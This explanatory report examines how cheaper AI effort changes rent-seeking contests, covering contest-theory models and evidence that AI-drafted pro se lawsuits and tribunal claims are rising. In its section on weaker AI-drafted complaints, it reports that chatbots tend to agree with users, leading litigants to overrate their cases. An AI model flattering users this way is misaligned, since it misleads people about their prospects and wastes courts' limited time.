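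When A's price falls, B can't match A's effort and cuts its spending from 25 to about 8. Facing less competition, A also spends about 8, but gets ten times as much effort for it as B does. *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* (Cornes and Hartley, 2002) shows that a large enough gap between two rivals can bring the wasted share of the prize as close to zero as you like.

This saving lasts only until B adopts the tool too. B then gains about 24, and A loses nearly 58. Both end up with the same expected gain as at the start, minus any subscription fee for the tool. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) finds a similar arms race in a model of competition for places in academic research, where each applicant has good reason to use AI and all then need to do more just to keep their standing.

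Even the temporary saving depends on the lottery formula, in which extra effort by the side that is ahead always makes the other side's effort less effective. Sorokin and Matros call this suppression. They point out that a leader's effort can also help the side behind, as when patents are weak and a firm learns from its rival's research. Something similar may happen in a lawsuit if one side can feed the other's careful brief into a model and reuse its research. A lead would then discourage the opponent less.

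### Claims that were too small to bring

So far, the contest was already under way when effort became cheaper. But many disputes never start, like the $200 bill that was not worth an hour of a lawyer's time. Suppose a landlord's management company keeps $300 of a tenant's deposit. To contest it, the tenant has to spend $200 worth of time learning the rules and gathering the papers. The company handles such disputes every week and can start for $20. After that, both pay the same price per unit of argument, and *r* is 1.

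If they fight, each side spends $75 on argument and wins half the time, so each expects to gain $75 before starting costs. After starting costs, the tenant would expect to lose $125 by filing, and so doesn't file. If an AI assistant cuts the tenant's starting cost to $5, the tenant expects to gain $70 and files. The two sides now spend a total of $175 on a $300 dispute that used to cost them nothing.

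Cornes and Hartley's general rule is that people join a contest only if their expected gain covers the cost of entry. With two equal rivals and *r* = 1, that gain is a quarter of the prize. Cheaper entry therefore means that, against a company that always fights, the tenant can justify bringing a dispute over as little as $20, where the minimum used to be $800.

Some of the $175 may be spent productively. If the company has been keeping deposits it owes, the prospect of claims may stop it, and tenants can then rent with more confidence. The contest model leaves out this benefit because it counts only what the two sides spend.

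### More rivals and sharper contests

A lawsuit usually has two sides, but a grant or licence is open to many applicants. With *r* = 1, four rivals use up 75 per cent of the prize and ten use up 90 per cent, before counting the cost of entering. In Cornes and Hartley's model, rivals decide in turn whether to pay a fixed fee and join. If the prize is 100 and the fee is 30, one firm joins, wins unopposed and wastes only its fee. If the fee is 20, two join and spend 90, including 40 in fees. If the fee is 1, ten join and use up the whole prize.

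Cheaper entry does the most damage where high costs used to keep out all but one firm. Where firms kept entering until another entrant could expect no profit, most of the prize was already being wasted, and lower fees mainly bring more applications.

*Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Sekeris, 2024) finds that people who overestimate how much their effort will achieve are more likely to enter a contest, and that when there are more than two rivals, they can together spend more than the prize is worth. With only two evenly matched rivals, overconfidence lowers spending. An AI assistant that makes its users overconfident could therefore increase waste in a crowded grant competition.

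Waste also grows if effort counts for more. With two rivals, raising *r* from 1 to 2 doubles total spending from 50 to the full 100. AI could raise *r*, for example by letting a judge's staff check every argument, so that a thorough filing beats a thin one more reliably. It could also lower *r* if every filing is polished and readers stop being impressed.

Waste also depends on how much harder effort gets with each extra hour. A lawyer's tenth hour is harder than the first, while a model's thousandth page takes the same compute as its first. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) gives the share of the prize wasted in a Tullock contest with *n* rivals as (1/*γ*)(*n* − 1)/*n*, when the cost of effort rises as a power *γ* of the amount. If *γ* is 2 for people and 1 for machines, replacing people with machines would raise the waste between two rivals from 25 to 50 per cent of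 the prize, even if the first hour cost the same as before.

### Does the gap or the proportion count?

The claim that spending stays flat assumes that the adjudicator responds to the ratio between the two sides' efforts. Under the lottery formula, 27.5 pages against 25 gives the same advantage as 2.75 against 2.5. If judges or reviewers instead respond to the difference in pages, a lead of 2.5 pages counts for more than a lead of 0.25, and bigger leads become worth buying as effort gets cheaper.

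*Success functions in large contests* (2024) works through a case of this kind. Many people compete, a fixed share of them win a prize worth *V*, and each person's result is their effort plus some luck. Effort *e* costs *Ae*², and each person spends *V*²/(4*A*) multiplied by a term for the luck. If *A* falls from 10 to 1, spending rises tenfold, at least as long as competing is still worthwhile.

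Corchón points out that in formulas based on gaps, the odds depend on whether you measure spending in dollars or cents. That is a good reason to prefer formulas based on proportions when effort is money, but a weaker one when effort means the quality of an argument. Nobody has established which kind of formula better describes judges or grant panels, so flat spending is a reasonable first guess that could be wrong.

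### The burden on whoever decides

Even if the parties spend no more, cheaper effort can raise the congestion cost, which is the burden that extra filings, claims or messages put on whoever must read and decide them. Suppose a court spends 1 to read each unit and the parties don't pay for it. In the first example, the court spends 5 when effort costs 10 a unit and 50 when effort costs 1. The parties still spend 50, so the total cost of the dispute rises from 55 to 100, the full value of the prize. If the price of effort fell to 0.1, the parties would file 500 units, and reading them would cost five times the value of the prize.

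No court would read them all. It might skim, or it might make people wait, which would hurt unrelated cases. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) notes a surge in proposals for research funding, which observers have linked to heavy use of AI. Reviewers may also put in less effort. In the model of journal reviewing in *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026), AI makes it easier for authors to polish a paper and for reviewers to turn in something that looks like a review without doing the work. How much polishing helps a paper then depends on how carefully reviewers read.

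Contestants sometimes filter the extra attempts themselves. *Search Contests* (2026) models rivals who pay for one attempt after another until they get one good enough to enter, much as someone might ask a model for many drafts. With two rivals and a prize of 100, each makes 5 attempts on average if an attempt costs 10, and 50 if it costs 1. Either way, their combined spending averages 100, the full value of the prize. If each submits only the last draft, the adjudicator has no more to read, though nearly all the drafts are discarded.

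### Contests to prove quality

In the contests above, effort wins the prize directly, but in others people use effort to show that they are good, which economists call signalling. A demanding application essay can sort candidates if strong ones find it easier to write, because weak ones then give up sooner.

For contests of this kind, Frankel and Kartik calculate the share of the reward that candidates burn in proving themselves. In their main case it is

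*β*/(*β* + *σ*).

Here *β* measures how steeply rewards rise with perceived ability, and *σ* measures how much less effort the signal takes for abler people. If both are 1, someone twice as able earns twice the reward and can produce the same essay with half the effort. Candidates then spend effort worth half of what they gain. The difficulty of the task doesn't appear in the formula. If essays become ten times easier for everyone, candidates write much better essays with the same total effort, because strong candidates still have to do enough that weaker ones wouldn't benefit from imitating them. For the same reason, Frankel and Kartik doubt that making college admission tests uniformly harder or easier would reduce the waste.

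AI may not make the task easier for everyone by the same proportion, though. If it helps weak writers most, *σ* falls. With *σ* at 0.25, someone twice as able saves only 16 per cent on the same essay, and the wasted share rises from 50 to 80 per cent. If abler candidates lose their advantage altogether, they have no more reason than anyone else to put effort into the essay, and employers can no longer use it to tell candidates apart. Frankel and Kartik find that the lost information can outweigh the saving when candidates differ widely in ability, and that the saving can matter more when they are similar.

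The number of candidates also matters. When *n* candidates compete for one place, with abilities spread evenly and *σ* = 1, they waste (*n* − 1)/*n* of its value, the same share as in the lottery contest. That is 50 per cent for two candidates and 90 per cent for ten. So an AI tool that makes it easier to apply can raise waste by bringing in more applicants, even though making the essay easier to write would not.

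These results apply only to signals that distinguish people from one another, and they exclude anything useful the effort produces. A student who studies to impress a college also learns something, and that learning is productive.

### Contests with several rounds

Many disputes go through several stages, like the patent fight between Apple and Samsung, which ran from 2011 to 2018 across several countries. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the contestants' combined effort never quite uses up the value of the prize if the contest can end after a finite number of rounds. An early win, even a lucky one, discourages the side that lost, and the leader can then ease off.

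In a best-of-three contest for the same prize of 100, with *r* = 1 in every round, each side spends about 16 in the first round. In the second, the first-round loser spends less than 5 and the winner 14. If the loser wins the second round, the two sides are even again and spend 25 each in the third. On average they spend 64 in total, compared with 50 in a single-round contest.

Deng and colleagues find that when only the number of wins on each side matters, as in a tug-of-war, making the contest ever longer doesn't close the remaining gap between spending and the prize. The gap does close when a lead never lasts. For example, if the prize goes to the first side to win a long run of rounds in a row, one loss wipes out all earlier progress, and the two sides spend nearly the full value of the prize.

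The cost of effort cancels out in every round, so cheaper effort doesn't change these figures by itself. But appeals also have starting costs. If AI lowers those enough to make it worth continuing a dispute that used to end at the first hearing, the contest changes from something like the single round to something like the best of three, and the parties waste more of the prize.

### What to look for

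People could check these models' predictions against court records, grant applications or insurance appeals. Where both sides have the tools, pages per case should rise about as fast as the price of a page falls, while win rates and spending per case should barely change. If one group starts winning more often, its opponents have probably been slower to adopt the tools, and the advantage should fade as they catch up. A lasting rise in spending per case would suggest that effort has more influence on who wins than it used to, or that adjudicators respond to the difference between the two sides' effort rather than the ratio.

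The number of cases should grow most in disputes over small sums, where the cost of starting a case used to deter people. Adjudicators' workload should grow faster than the number of cases because each case is also longer. Delays should lengthen unless courts and agencies add staff or limit what people can file.

Averages could mislead. If a court receives thousands of new $300 claims, average spending per case will fall and the average win rate may shift, even if nothing has changed in the cases people would have brought anyway. A fair test has to compare disputes over similar sums, between similar parties, before and after AI tools arrived.

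## When a technology improves both making and taking, which grows?

The contests in the previous section had prizes of a fixed size. But a firm that uses AI to draft its lawsuits can also use it to improve its products, and a more valuable business gives rivals more to sue over. *Technological Progress and Rent Seeking* (Glode and Ordoñez, 2024) models firms that use the same technology for making and taking. In the model, when the technology improves for a whole industry, firms move resources towards taking, even if it helps them create far more than it helps them take. This result depends on some assumptions about how taking works, and in the paper's worked example total output still grows over almost the whole range of improvement.

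### One firm, two uses of its resources

Two rival firms each have *b* units of resources, such as staff time or computing power. Each puts *s* units into creating surplus and the remaining *x* into appropriation, meaning taking part of the surplus its rival has created. In Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny's 1991 model, people chose either a productive or a rent-seeking occupation, and technology improved only production. In this model, each firm does both, and technology can improve both.

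Let *p* be the productivity of creating and *q* the productivity of taking. A firm that puts *s* units into creating produces a surplus of *p* · *y*(*s*). A firm that puts *x* units into taking gets a fraction *q* · *a*(*x*) of its rival's surplus. Both *y* and *a* grow with effort, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. Firm 1 then earns

*p y*(*s*₁) · [1 − *q a*(*x*₂)] + *p y*(*s*₂) · *q a*(*x*₁).

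The first term is what firm 1 creates minus the part firm 2 takes, and the second is what firm 1 takes from firm 2. As in the licence contest, the social loss is the *x* units that could have been used to create something.

Firm 1 has found its best split when one more unit would earn the same in either use:

*p y*′(*s*₁) · [1 − *q a*(*x*₂)] = *p y*(*s*₂) · *q a*′(*x*₁).

Here *y*′ and *a*′ are the gains from one extra unit of effort. Since *p* multiplies both sides, it cancels. If a new tool doubles what both firms can create, firm 1 earns twice as much from an extra unit of effort spent on creating. It also earns twice as much from an extra unit spent on taking, because firm 2 has twice the surplus to take from, so firm 1 has no reason to change how it splits its effort between the two.

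The productivity of taking, *q*, does not cancel, and a rise in it pushes resources towards taking in two ways. Firm 1 can take more with each unit of effort, and it keeps less of what it creates because firm 2 has also become better at taking.

The cancellation happens only because both firms have the new tool. If only firm 1 gets better at creating, firm 2 has no more surplus to take than before, so firm 1 puts more into creating. Firm 2 now faces a richer rival, so it puts more into taking.

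### The case with 25 units

Glode and Ordoñez illustrate this with *y*(*s*) = *s*/(1 + *s*), *a*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *x*) and 25 units of resources per firm. They set both productivities equal to a common value *φ* and raise it from 0 to 1. Two identical firms choose the same split, and the condition above becomes

(1 + *x*)(1 + *x* − *φx*) = *φs*(1 + *s*).

At *φ* = 0.5 this simplifies to (1 + *x*)(2 + *x*) = *s*(1 + *s*), which holds when *s* = *x* + 1, so each firm puts 12 units into taking and 13 into creating. At *φ* = 1 it simplifies to 1 + *x* = *s*(1 + *s*), and each firm puts only about 4.2 units into creating. The table gives solutions for several values of *φ*.

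| *φ* | Units spent on taking, of 25 | Share of each firm's surplus its rival takes | Output per firm | Output if nobody could take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8.6 | 22% | 0.236 | 0.240 |
| 0.5 | 12.0 | 46% | 0.464 | 0.481 |
| 0.75 | 15.3 | 70% | 0.680 | 0.721 |
| 0.97 | 19.7 | 92% | 0.817 | 0.933 |
| 1 | 20.8 | 95% | 0.808 | 0.962 |

Because the two firms are identical, each takes exactly as much as it loses, and neither comes out ahead. At *φ* = 1, each firm spends more than four fifths of its resources on taking from the other.

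At *φ* = 0.5 firms divert almost half of their resources but lose only 3 per cent of output, because *s*/(1 + *s*) flattens quickly. A firm's first unit produces half of its maximum possible output, and the next 12 raise that only to 93 per cent. A business in which the twentieth engineer is nearly as useful as the tenth would lose more by moving engineers to legal work.

Glode and Ordoñez emphasise that better technology can reduce output. In this example, output falls only at the very end of the range, by about 1 per cent after peaking at a *φ* of about 0.97.

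Output can also grow rapidly while the share of resources spent on taking rises. Suppose a new tool makes firms ten times as productive at creating but raises *q* only from 0.5 to 0.6. Taking rises, as the model predicts, from 12 units to about 13.3. Output still grows 9.9-fold, compared with tenfold if firms had kept their old split.

### More resources or better taking?

Glode and Ordoñez keep the budget at 25 in this example and change the productivities. Cheap AI may also increase the budget, by giving firms far more cognitive work to allocate without making any unit of it better at taking. The calculations in the rest of this subsection extend their example and do not appear in their article.

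At *φ* = 0.5, firms always put one more unit into creating than into taking, so taking gets (*b* − 1)/2 units. That is 48 per cent of a budget of 25, 49.5 per cent of a budget of 100 and just under half of any larger budget. By contrast, raising *q* from 0.5 to 1 with the budget fixed at 25 increases the share from 48 to 83 per cent. The share that goes to taking also levels off as the budget grows at other values of *q* below 1. At *q* = 0.9, it is 71 per cent of a budget of 25 and never exceeds 75 per cent.

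On these figures, the answer depends on whether AI makes taking more effective. A model that does a paralegal's usual work for a hundredth of the price mostly adds resources, while one that finds winning arguments the paralegal would have missed raises *q*.

The result depends on the formula for taking, though. With *a*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *x*), a firm can never take more than a fraction *q* of its rival's surplus. A 2022 draft of *Technological Progress and Rent Seeking* also includes formulas without that ceiling, in which output and takings grow as powers of effort. If both grow with the square root of effort, the draft's condition means that the fraction of resources firms devote to taking equals the fraction of surplus they take.

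Suppose *q* is 0.1, so that a firm spending *x* units on taking gets a fraction 0.1√*x* of its rival's surplus. Firms with 25 units each put a quarter of them into taking, which leaves 18.75 for creating. Firms with 50 units put in half, leaving 25, and firms with 75 put in three quarters, leaving 18.75 again. Tripling the budget from 25 to 75 units therefore adds nothing to output, even though no unit has become better at taking.

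Whether abundance alone is harmful therefore depends on whether opportunities for taking run out. A company with three patents soon runs out of suits to bring, whatever legal work costs, while a company whose rivals sign thousands of contracts a year can always look for another clause to dispute.

### When the prediction fails

Glode and Ordoñez also state the general condition behind their result. Improving technology draws resources into taking when

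(growth in the weight of taking in profit) + (growth in what an extra unit of taking achieves)

is larger than the same sum for creating, with all four measured as proportional changes.

In the 25-unit example at *φ* = 0.5, suppose the technology improves by 1 per cent and firms have not yet changed their split between creating and taking. An extra unit spent on taking earns about 2 per cent more, because the effort is 1 per cent more effective and the rival has 1 per cent more to take. An extra unit spent on creating produces 1 per cent more, but the share the firm keeps falls by about 0.86 per cent, so it earns about 0.14 per cent more. Even a much faster improvement in creating would not reverse this order in this model, because any improvement in creating raises both returns equally.

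Glode and Ordoñez offer a payoff that reverses the prediction. A firm earns its own output, plus what it takes, minus what others take from it, and its takings don't depend on how much its rival has created, as when two firms fight over a fixed sum of money. With the same 25 units and the same formulas, the firms start by splitting their resources evenly between creating and taking. If only creating becomes four times as productive, they cut taking from 12.5 units to 8, whereas in the original model the split would not have changed. If creating and taking both become four times as productive, the split stays even.

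So a lot depends on whether prizes grow with the wealth of the people who hold them. Glode and Ordoñez argue that they usually do, and give lawsuits and lobbying as examples. They assume the lawsuit is socially wasteful, and that a winning plaintiff collects the award or everything the defendant has, whichever is smaller. If the award is 100, the plaintiff gets 60 from a defendant who has 60, and 90 from one who has 90. Progress that enriches defendants therefore makes suing more attractive, but only until they have 100, because the plaintiff can't collect more than the award.

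Glode and Ordoñez's result therefore requires awards large enough to bankrupt the loser. Many disputes are over smaller amounts. The landlord's company in the previous section could easily pay the $300 deposit, and the tenant would not win more if the company's profits doubled. When the payoff is fixed like this, the prediction can reverse, and resources move towards legal work only if AI improves legal work proportionally more than it improves production.

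Lobbying fits the model better. In the paper's example, a government taxes two sectors and divides the revenue between them, and each sector lobbies for a larger share. Revenue grows as the sectors grow richer, and a better lobbying tool pulls resources out of production. The prediction would be weaker for lobbying over a single licence whose value did not grow with the economy.

The prediction can also fail when firms can defend themselves. In the basic model they can't, so better tools for taking always raise the share that rivals get. Glode and Ordoñez extend the model so that the share depends on the difference between the two firms' efforts, and firms still move resources into the contest as tools improve. But if the share depends on the ratio of efforts, as in Tullock's lottery, a tool that makes every firm's effort twice as effective leaves the shares unchanged. By the general condition,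 firms would then keep their old split between production and the contest, even as the prizes grew.

### Budgets, customers and evidence

The fixed budget is the least realistic assumption for AI. Each unit a firm uses for taking is one it can't use for creating, which suits an industry that competes for a limited number of skilled people. Glode and Ordoñez let firms bid for resources, but the total supply stays the same and only the price changes. Firms will pay 86 per cent more for a unit at *φ* = 0.5 than they would if nobody could take, and 15 per cent more at *φ* = 1. Glode and Ordoñez suggest that this helps explain high pay in finance, and they develop a version of the model for high-speed traders.

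If firms can instead buy as much computing power as they like at a steady price, better technology for creating also increases taking. Each unit of computing power becomes more valuable, so firms buy more. In the 25-unit example at *q* = 0.5, they put half of each additional purchase into taking, so the amount of taking grows even though its share barely does. The social loss is also different. It consists of the chips and electricity that taking uses up, and creating can grow at the same time.

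The basic model has no customers either. Firms keep the whole surplus they create, so the model counts any gain one firm makes at its rival's expense as a pure transfer. The 2022 draft applies this to product imitation, where a firm reverse-engineers its rival's product and captures part of the market. But if a copy sells for $7 where the original sold for $10, each buyer saves $3, and some people who could not afford the original can buy the copy. Some of what the model classes as taking is therefore ordinary competition. Imitation can still do harm by discouraging the next invention, but the model can't show whether that harm outweighs the buyers' savings.

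An analysis that leaves out customers can also miss some rent-seeking. Glode and Ordoñez give higher markups on unsophisticated customers as an example. A firm that uses AI to find customers who won't notice a fee, and then charges them, takes money from them directly, even if its rivals spend nothing.

Glode and Ordoñez point to trends that fit their model but do not test it on firms' decisions. The trends include more patent suits, more spending on lobbying and a legal profession that has grown faster than the American population since the 1940s. In the 2022 draft, they also note that American economic growth fell from 4.3 per cent a year in the 1960s to 1.6 per cent in 2011–20. Each trend has other possible causes. More complicated regulation also creates work for lawyers and lobbyists, and economists have many explanations for slower growth.

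A direct test would compare how firms divide their staff between making and taking before and after a shared tool arrives, in industries where the tool helps with taking and in others where it does not. This would be difficult because outsiders cannot easily tell which resources go into which activity.

*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2024) estimates that a loss of rents offset 60 to 90 per cent of the productivity gains from American automation between 1980 and 2016. Rents here are the part of workers' wages above what they could earn elsewhere, and they disappear when firms automate well-paid jobs. The study is about which workers firms replace with machines and doesn't measure spending on contests. It therefore supports Glode and Ordoñez only as evidence that firms' private incentives can waste much of a technology's benefit.

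### A model built around generative AI

Glode and Ordoñez mention AI only as one of several technologies. Zhang and Zhang (2025) model generative AI specifically in *AI-Enabled Rent-Seeking*, where it has two opposing effects. It makes information easier to find and check, which lowers the income of people who profit from knowing what others don't. It also makes manipulation easier, for example by fabricating expert reports or planting false data in the material that trains other AI systems. In terms of the model above, easier checking lowers *q* and easier fabrication raises it.

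Their model tracks how transparent a market is. In each period transparency rises by an amount *γ*, thanks to AI, and falls by *δ* times the average amount of manipulation, *R*. It stops changing only when the two cancel out, which means that

*R* = *γ*/*δ*.

So the more AI improves transparency, the more manipulation there is in the long run. Zhang and Zhang argue the opposite in their text, that a large transparency gain may reduce rent-seeking. The tax they recommend does not appear in the formula, so it cannot lower long-run manipulation either, although they offer a proof in their appendix that it does. These results come from how they wrote the transparency equation, and it would be a mistake to read them as predictions about markets.

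Zhang and Zhang also simulate about 100 agents who can post fake content on a social media platform. Fake content falls from near its starting level of 1 to almost nothing within 20 rounds. But the simulation includes detection, fines and damage to reputation, and they chose the strength of each. They say they had no large dataset to set the parameters or check the results. The paper usefully separates two effects of AI on rents from information, but it gives little reason to expect either to outweigh the other.

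### Reduce the payoff to taking, or subsidise creating?

Glode and Ordoñez conclude from their model that governments should make taking less profitable by taxing its returns, penalising it or strengthening property rights. They warn that subsidies for creating may backfire, because a larger surplus gives rivals more to take.

Their own model supports only part of this. A subsidy that doubled *p* alone would double output without changing how each firm splits its resources between making and taking. By comparison, abolishing taking at *φ* = 0.5 would raise output by less than 4 per cent. The subsidy does worse if the technology it pays for also raises *q*, or if firms respond by buying more resources and spending some of them on taking. Public money for a drug that cures one disease carries less of this risk than money for general-purpose computing, which law firms can use as easily as laboratories.

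The case for curbing taking gets stronger as taking becomes more effective. At *φ* = 1, abolishing taking would raise output by 19 per cent. In the square-root example, it would raise output by 15 per cent with 25 units per firm and by 41 per cent with 50. A government that expects AI to be good at taking therefore has more to gain from working on the rules early, while the amounts at stake still look small.

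A government must be able to recognise taking in order to tax it. The 2022 draft describes a technology firm whose legal department looks for loopholes in rivals' patents and also protects the firm's own patents from infringement. A tax on legal spending would fall on both activities.

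## What has AI done to litigation so far?

A lawsuit is a contest that leaves a public record, so researchers can track who sues, how much the court has to read, and how the case ends. Most of their findings concern pro se litigants, people who go to court without a lawyer. Americans have had a statutory right to do this in federal court since 1789, but few could write a complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit) that met the court's requirements. A chatbot can now draft one in minutes.

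### More people sue without a lawyer

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million civil cases in American federal courts from 2005 onwards, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. For most of that period, about 11 per cent of cases were pro se. The share was still 11.4 per cent in the 2023 financial year, then rose to 14.5 per cent in 2024 and 16.8 per cent in 2025. The number of cases with lawyers stayed about the same, so there is no sign that people stopped hiring them.

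In 2025, federal courts received 41,490 pro se cases (those in which at least one side has no lawyer), up from an average of 23,210 a year before 2023. The increase equals about 8 per cent of all the civil cases these courts used to receive in a year. The number of plaintiffs without a lawyer roughly doubled, from 19,705 to 39,167, while the number of defendants without one fell from 4,650 to 3,896.

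The pro se share grew mostly in the kinds of case where people had often gone without a lawyer before, such as civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination. It barely changed in patent, product liability and insurance cases. A civil rights plaintiff mainly has to set out what happened in a form the court accepts, and a chatbot can help with that. A patent suit also needs expert witnesses and long exchanges of evidence.

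Each pro se case also makes more work than before. Federal courts log every motion, reply, order and hearing as an entry on the case's docket. By the second quarter of 2025, the average pro se case produced 23.3 entries in its first 180 days, up from 16.9. Each court also had nearly 90 per cent more of these cases, so pro se entries per court rose by 158 per cent. The contest models predict that workload will grow faster than the number of cases when it becomes easier to compete.

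Cases have not been taking longer, at least in federal courts, where about the same share of pro se cases ended within 180 days as in 2015–2019. Congress fixes the number of judges, and current guidance bars judges from using AI to draft opinions, so they and their staff are probably either working harder or giving each document less attention.

### Did AI cause the increase?

To check for AI use, Shah and Levy took 200 random complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1.0 per cent in 2023, 3.5 per cent in 2024, 10.5 per cent in 2025 and 18.0 per cent in early 2026. The sample includes complaints by lawyers. It probably has too few by people without lawyers, because lawyers, journalists and legal researchers supply most of the archive it comes from.

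Shah and Levy describe their study as "necessarily descriptive" because everyone gained access to chatbots at the same time, leaving no courts or people without AI for comparison. They show that pro se filing was stable for about twenty years and then rose sharply. They say this pattern is hard to explain without AI, but they do not claim to have measured AI's effect on filing.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers two other explanations. One is financial hardship. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind get sued and can't afford lawyers. The other is that federal agencies stopped bringing cases on behalf of the public. By October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new litigation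 and lost 70 per cent of its lawyers. People these agencies would once have protected may now be suing for themselves.

Neither hardship nor weaker enforcement fits the whole pattern. The agencies began to retreat from enforcement in 2025, but the pro se share had already jumped in the financial year that ended in September 2024. People sued by creditors appear in the records as defendants, and the number of defendants without lawyers fell. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) also found that the share of pro se litigants with fee waivers, which courts grant to people too poor to pay, fell from 42.3 to 35.9 per cent after ChatGPT's release. Both factors may still explain some of the growth, and neither study separates their effect from AI's.

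The amount of AI text in court documents is also uncertain. Georgetown Law objects that the benchmark behind Pangram's reputation did not include legal writing. Shah and Levy found only one false alarm in 800 older complaints, which suggests that Pangram rarely mistakes a lawyer's prose for a machine's, but doesn't show how much AI text it misses.

Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* examines complaints from four state courts. In Santa Clara, the share of examined complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. But one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 per cent of the same 2026 Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. Lawyers use a narrow vocabulary and repeat stock phrases, which makes AI drafting harder to detect.

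The Stanford researchers therefore needed filings that they knew AI had helped write. They found them in a list of cases with invented citations, which the legal researcher Damien Charlotin has kept since 2025. By April 2026 the list had more than 1,200 cases, about 800 of them American, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). The researchers then estimated what share of new complaints looked more like these filings than like ones from before ChatGPT. They consider the estimate conservative, and the method probably works best on unedited chatbot text. The figure of a third also excludes debt collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026).

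Some state court filings are drafted with AI, but that doesn't prove AI has increased the number of cases. Civil filings in state courts rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mostly because of contract disputes, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. The National Center for State Courts doesn't know whether AI caused the increase. It's doubtful, because in 2023 Pangram flagged only 1 per cent of federal complaints for AI text, and the share of federal cases involving people without lawyers had not yet changed.

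### Are the new cases weaker?

If filing gets easier, people should start bringing cases that were not worth the trouble before, and these should be weaker on average. Shah and Levy looked for this and found little sign of it. Cohen-Sasson, however, found that complaints with signs of AI drafting did worse.

Cohen-Sasson estimates that AI helped write 13.9 per cent of recent pro se complaints (those filed without a lawyer), excluding those on a court's standard form. The study scored 12,842 pro se complaints on three features of AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some people write like this without AI, so the estimate subtracts the share of complaints that scored as high before ChatGPT.

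The high-scoring complaints had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, against 4.4 in other complaints from the same period. Judges dismissed a larger share of them, and 47.8 per cent ended before the defendant had formally responded, against 39.0 per cent of the others.

| | Shah and Levy | Cohen-Sasson |
|---|---|---|
| Groups compared | Pro se cases before and after the arrival of capable chatbots | Recent free-form complaints without and with signs of AI drafting |
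| Types of case | All except prisoners' cases and mass litigation | Civil rights and "other statutory" |
| Share that judges dismissed | 60%, then 63% | 53.6% without, 61.1% with |
| Plaintiffs' wins | Under 1% of cases that ended within 180 days, in both periods | 8.4% without and 6.4% with, of cases that reached a clear judgment |

The win rates in the last column are too uncertain to compare. Only 47 of the flagged cases reached a clear judgment, and plaintiffs won about three of them.

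The two sets of dismissal figures are compatible. If about one complaint in seven shows signs of AI drafting, and judges dismiss those 7.5 percentage points more often than the rest, the overall dismissal rate rises by only about one point. That would be hard to detect in a before-and-after comparison like Shah and Levy's.

The comparisons also cover different people. Shah and Levy's includes everyone whom AI may have brought to court, even those who only asked a chatbot for advice, while Cohen-Sasson's picks out people who filed text that still read like a chatbot's. These filers may have been less careful or had weaker cases to begin with, and some of the comparison group probably used AI too, so the gap doesn't show that AI makes a given complaint worse. Shah and Levy's averages could have stayed steady because AI improved the cases that people would have brought anyway while adding weaker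 ones.

Cohen-Sasson suggests three reasons why a more polished complaint might do worse. Federal judges ask whether the facts in a complaint make the claim plausible, and a chatbot is better at supplying citations than at drawing out the details of what happened to one person. Easier drafting may also lead people to file weaker claims. And chatbots tend to agree with their users, so people may come to think their cases are stronger than they are. Cohen-Sasson could not separate these explanations, but found that 79.4 per cent of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70.2 per cent of the others, so serial litigants did not file most of them.

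Georgetown Law reads Shah and Levy's figures more favourably, pointing out that pro se litigants lost 13 per cent of their cases after ChatGPT's release, down from 19, and settled 23 per cent, up from 20. But dismissals also rose by three points, so the rise in settlements matches only about half of the fall in losses.

### What judges say

Judges disagree about these documents. The American judge Maritza Braswell finds cases in which people represent themselves easier to rule on when they have used AI, even though the extra filings may be adding to judges' workloads, according to *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026). She sees errors but can often follow the argument better than when the litigant wrote alone, according to The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling*.

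In an October 2026 ruling, Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal wrote that courts were receiving long, incomprehensible submissions full of legal-sounding language, in an increasingly aggressive tone (Mach, 2026, *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*). She suspected that AI had written some of them. "Judges are a limited human resource," she wrote, and they would not always have time to explain why an AI-generated argument was baseless. Amy Salyzyn, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, has heard similar complaints from other Canadian judges and tribunal members.

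The judges may disagree partly because they have to decide different things. A judge who must work out what happened to a plaintiff benefits from a clear account, even one with bad citations. An appeal court mostly deals with legal arguments, and each extra argument takes time to reject, however well written.

### Australia's workplace tribunal

Australia's Fair Work Commission, a national tribunal that hears claims from people who have lost their jobs, has seen a larger increase than the American federal courts. It used to receive about 30,000 matters a year, according to Information Age's *AI floods Fair Work claims*. The Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) reports a record 44,075 for the year to June 2025. It received almost as many in the first ten months of the following year, a pace of nearly 53,000 a year. It also has to cut its budget by about 11 per cent, according to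 QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals 'perfect storm' as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026).

The commission's president, Adam Hatcher, attributes most of the growth to AI. Dismissal claims used to rise and fall with the labour market, but Hatcher's *President's statement* (2026) says this relationship broke down at about the time popular chatbots arrived. New laws have widened the commission's powers since 2022, but HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?* notes that Hatcher says the growth is in traditional types of claim. *Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026) reports preliminary findings from the commission's research, which suggest that 40 to 50 per cent of applicants in dismissal cases use AI. This makes AI a likely cause, though it doesn't show how many of those people would have applied without it.

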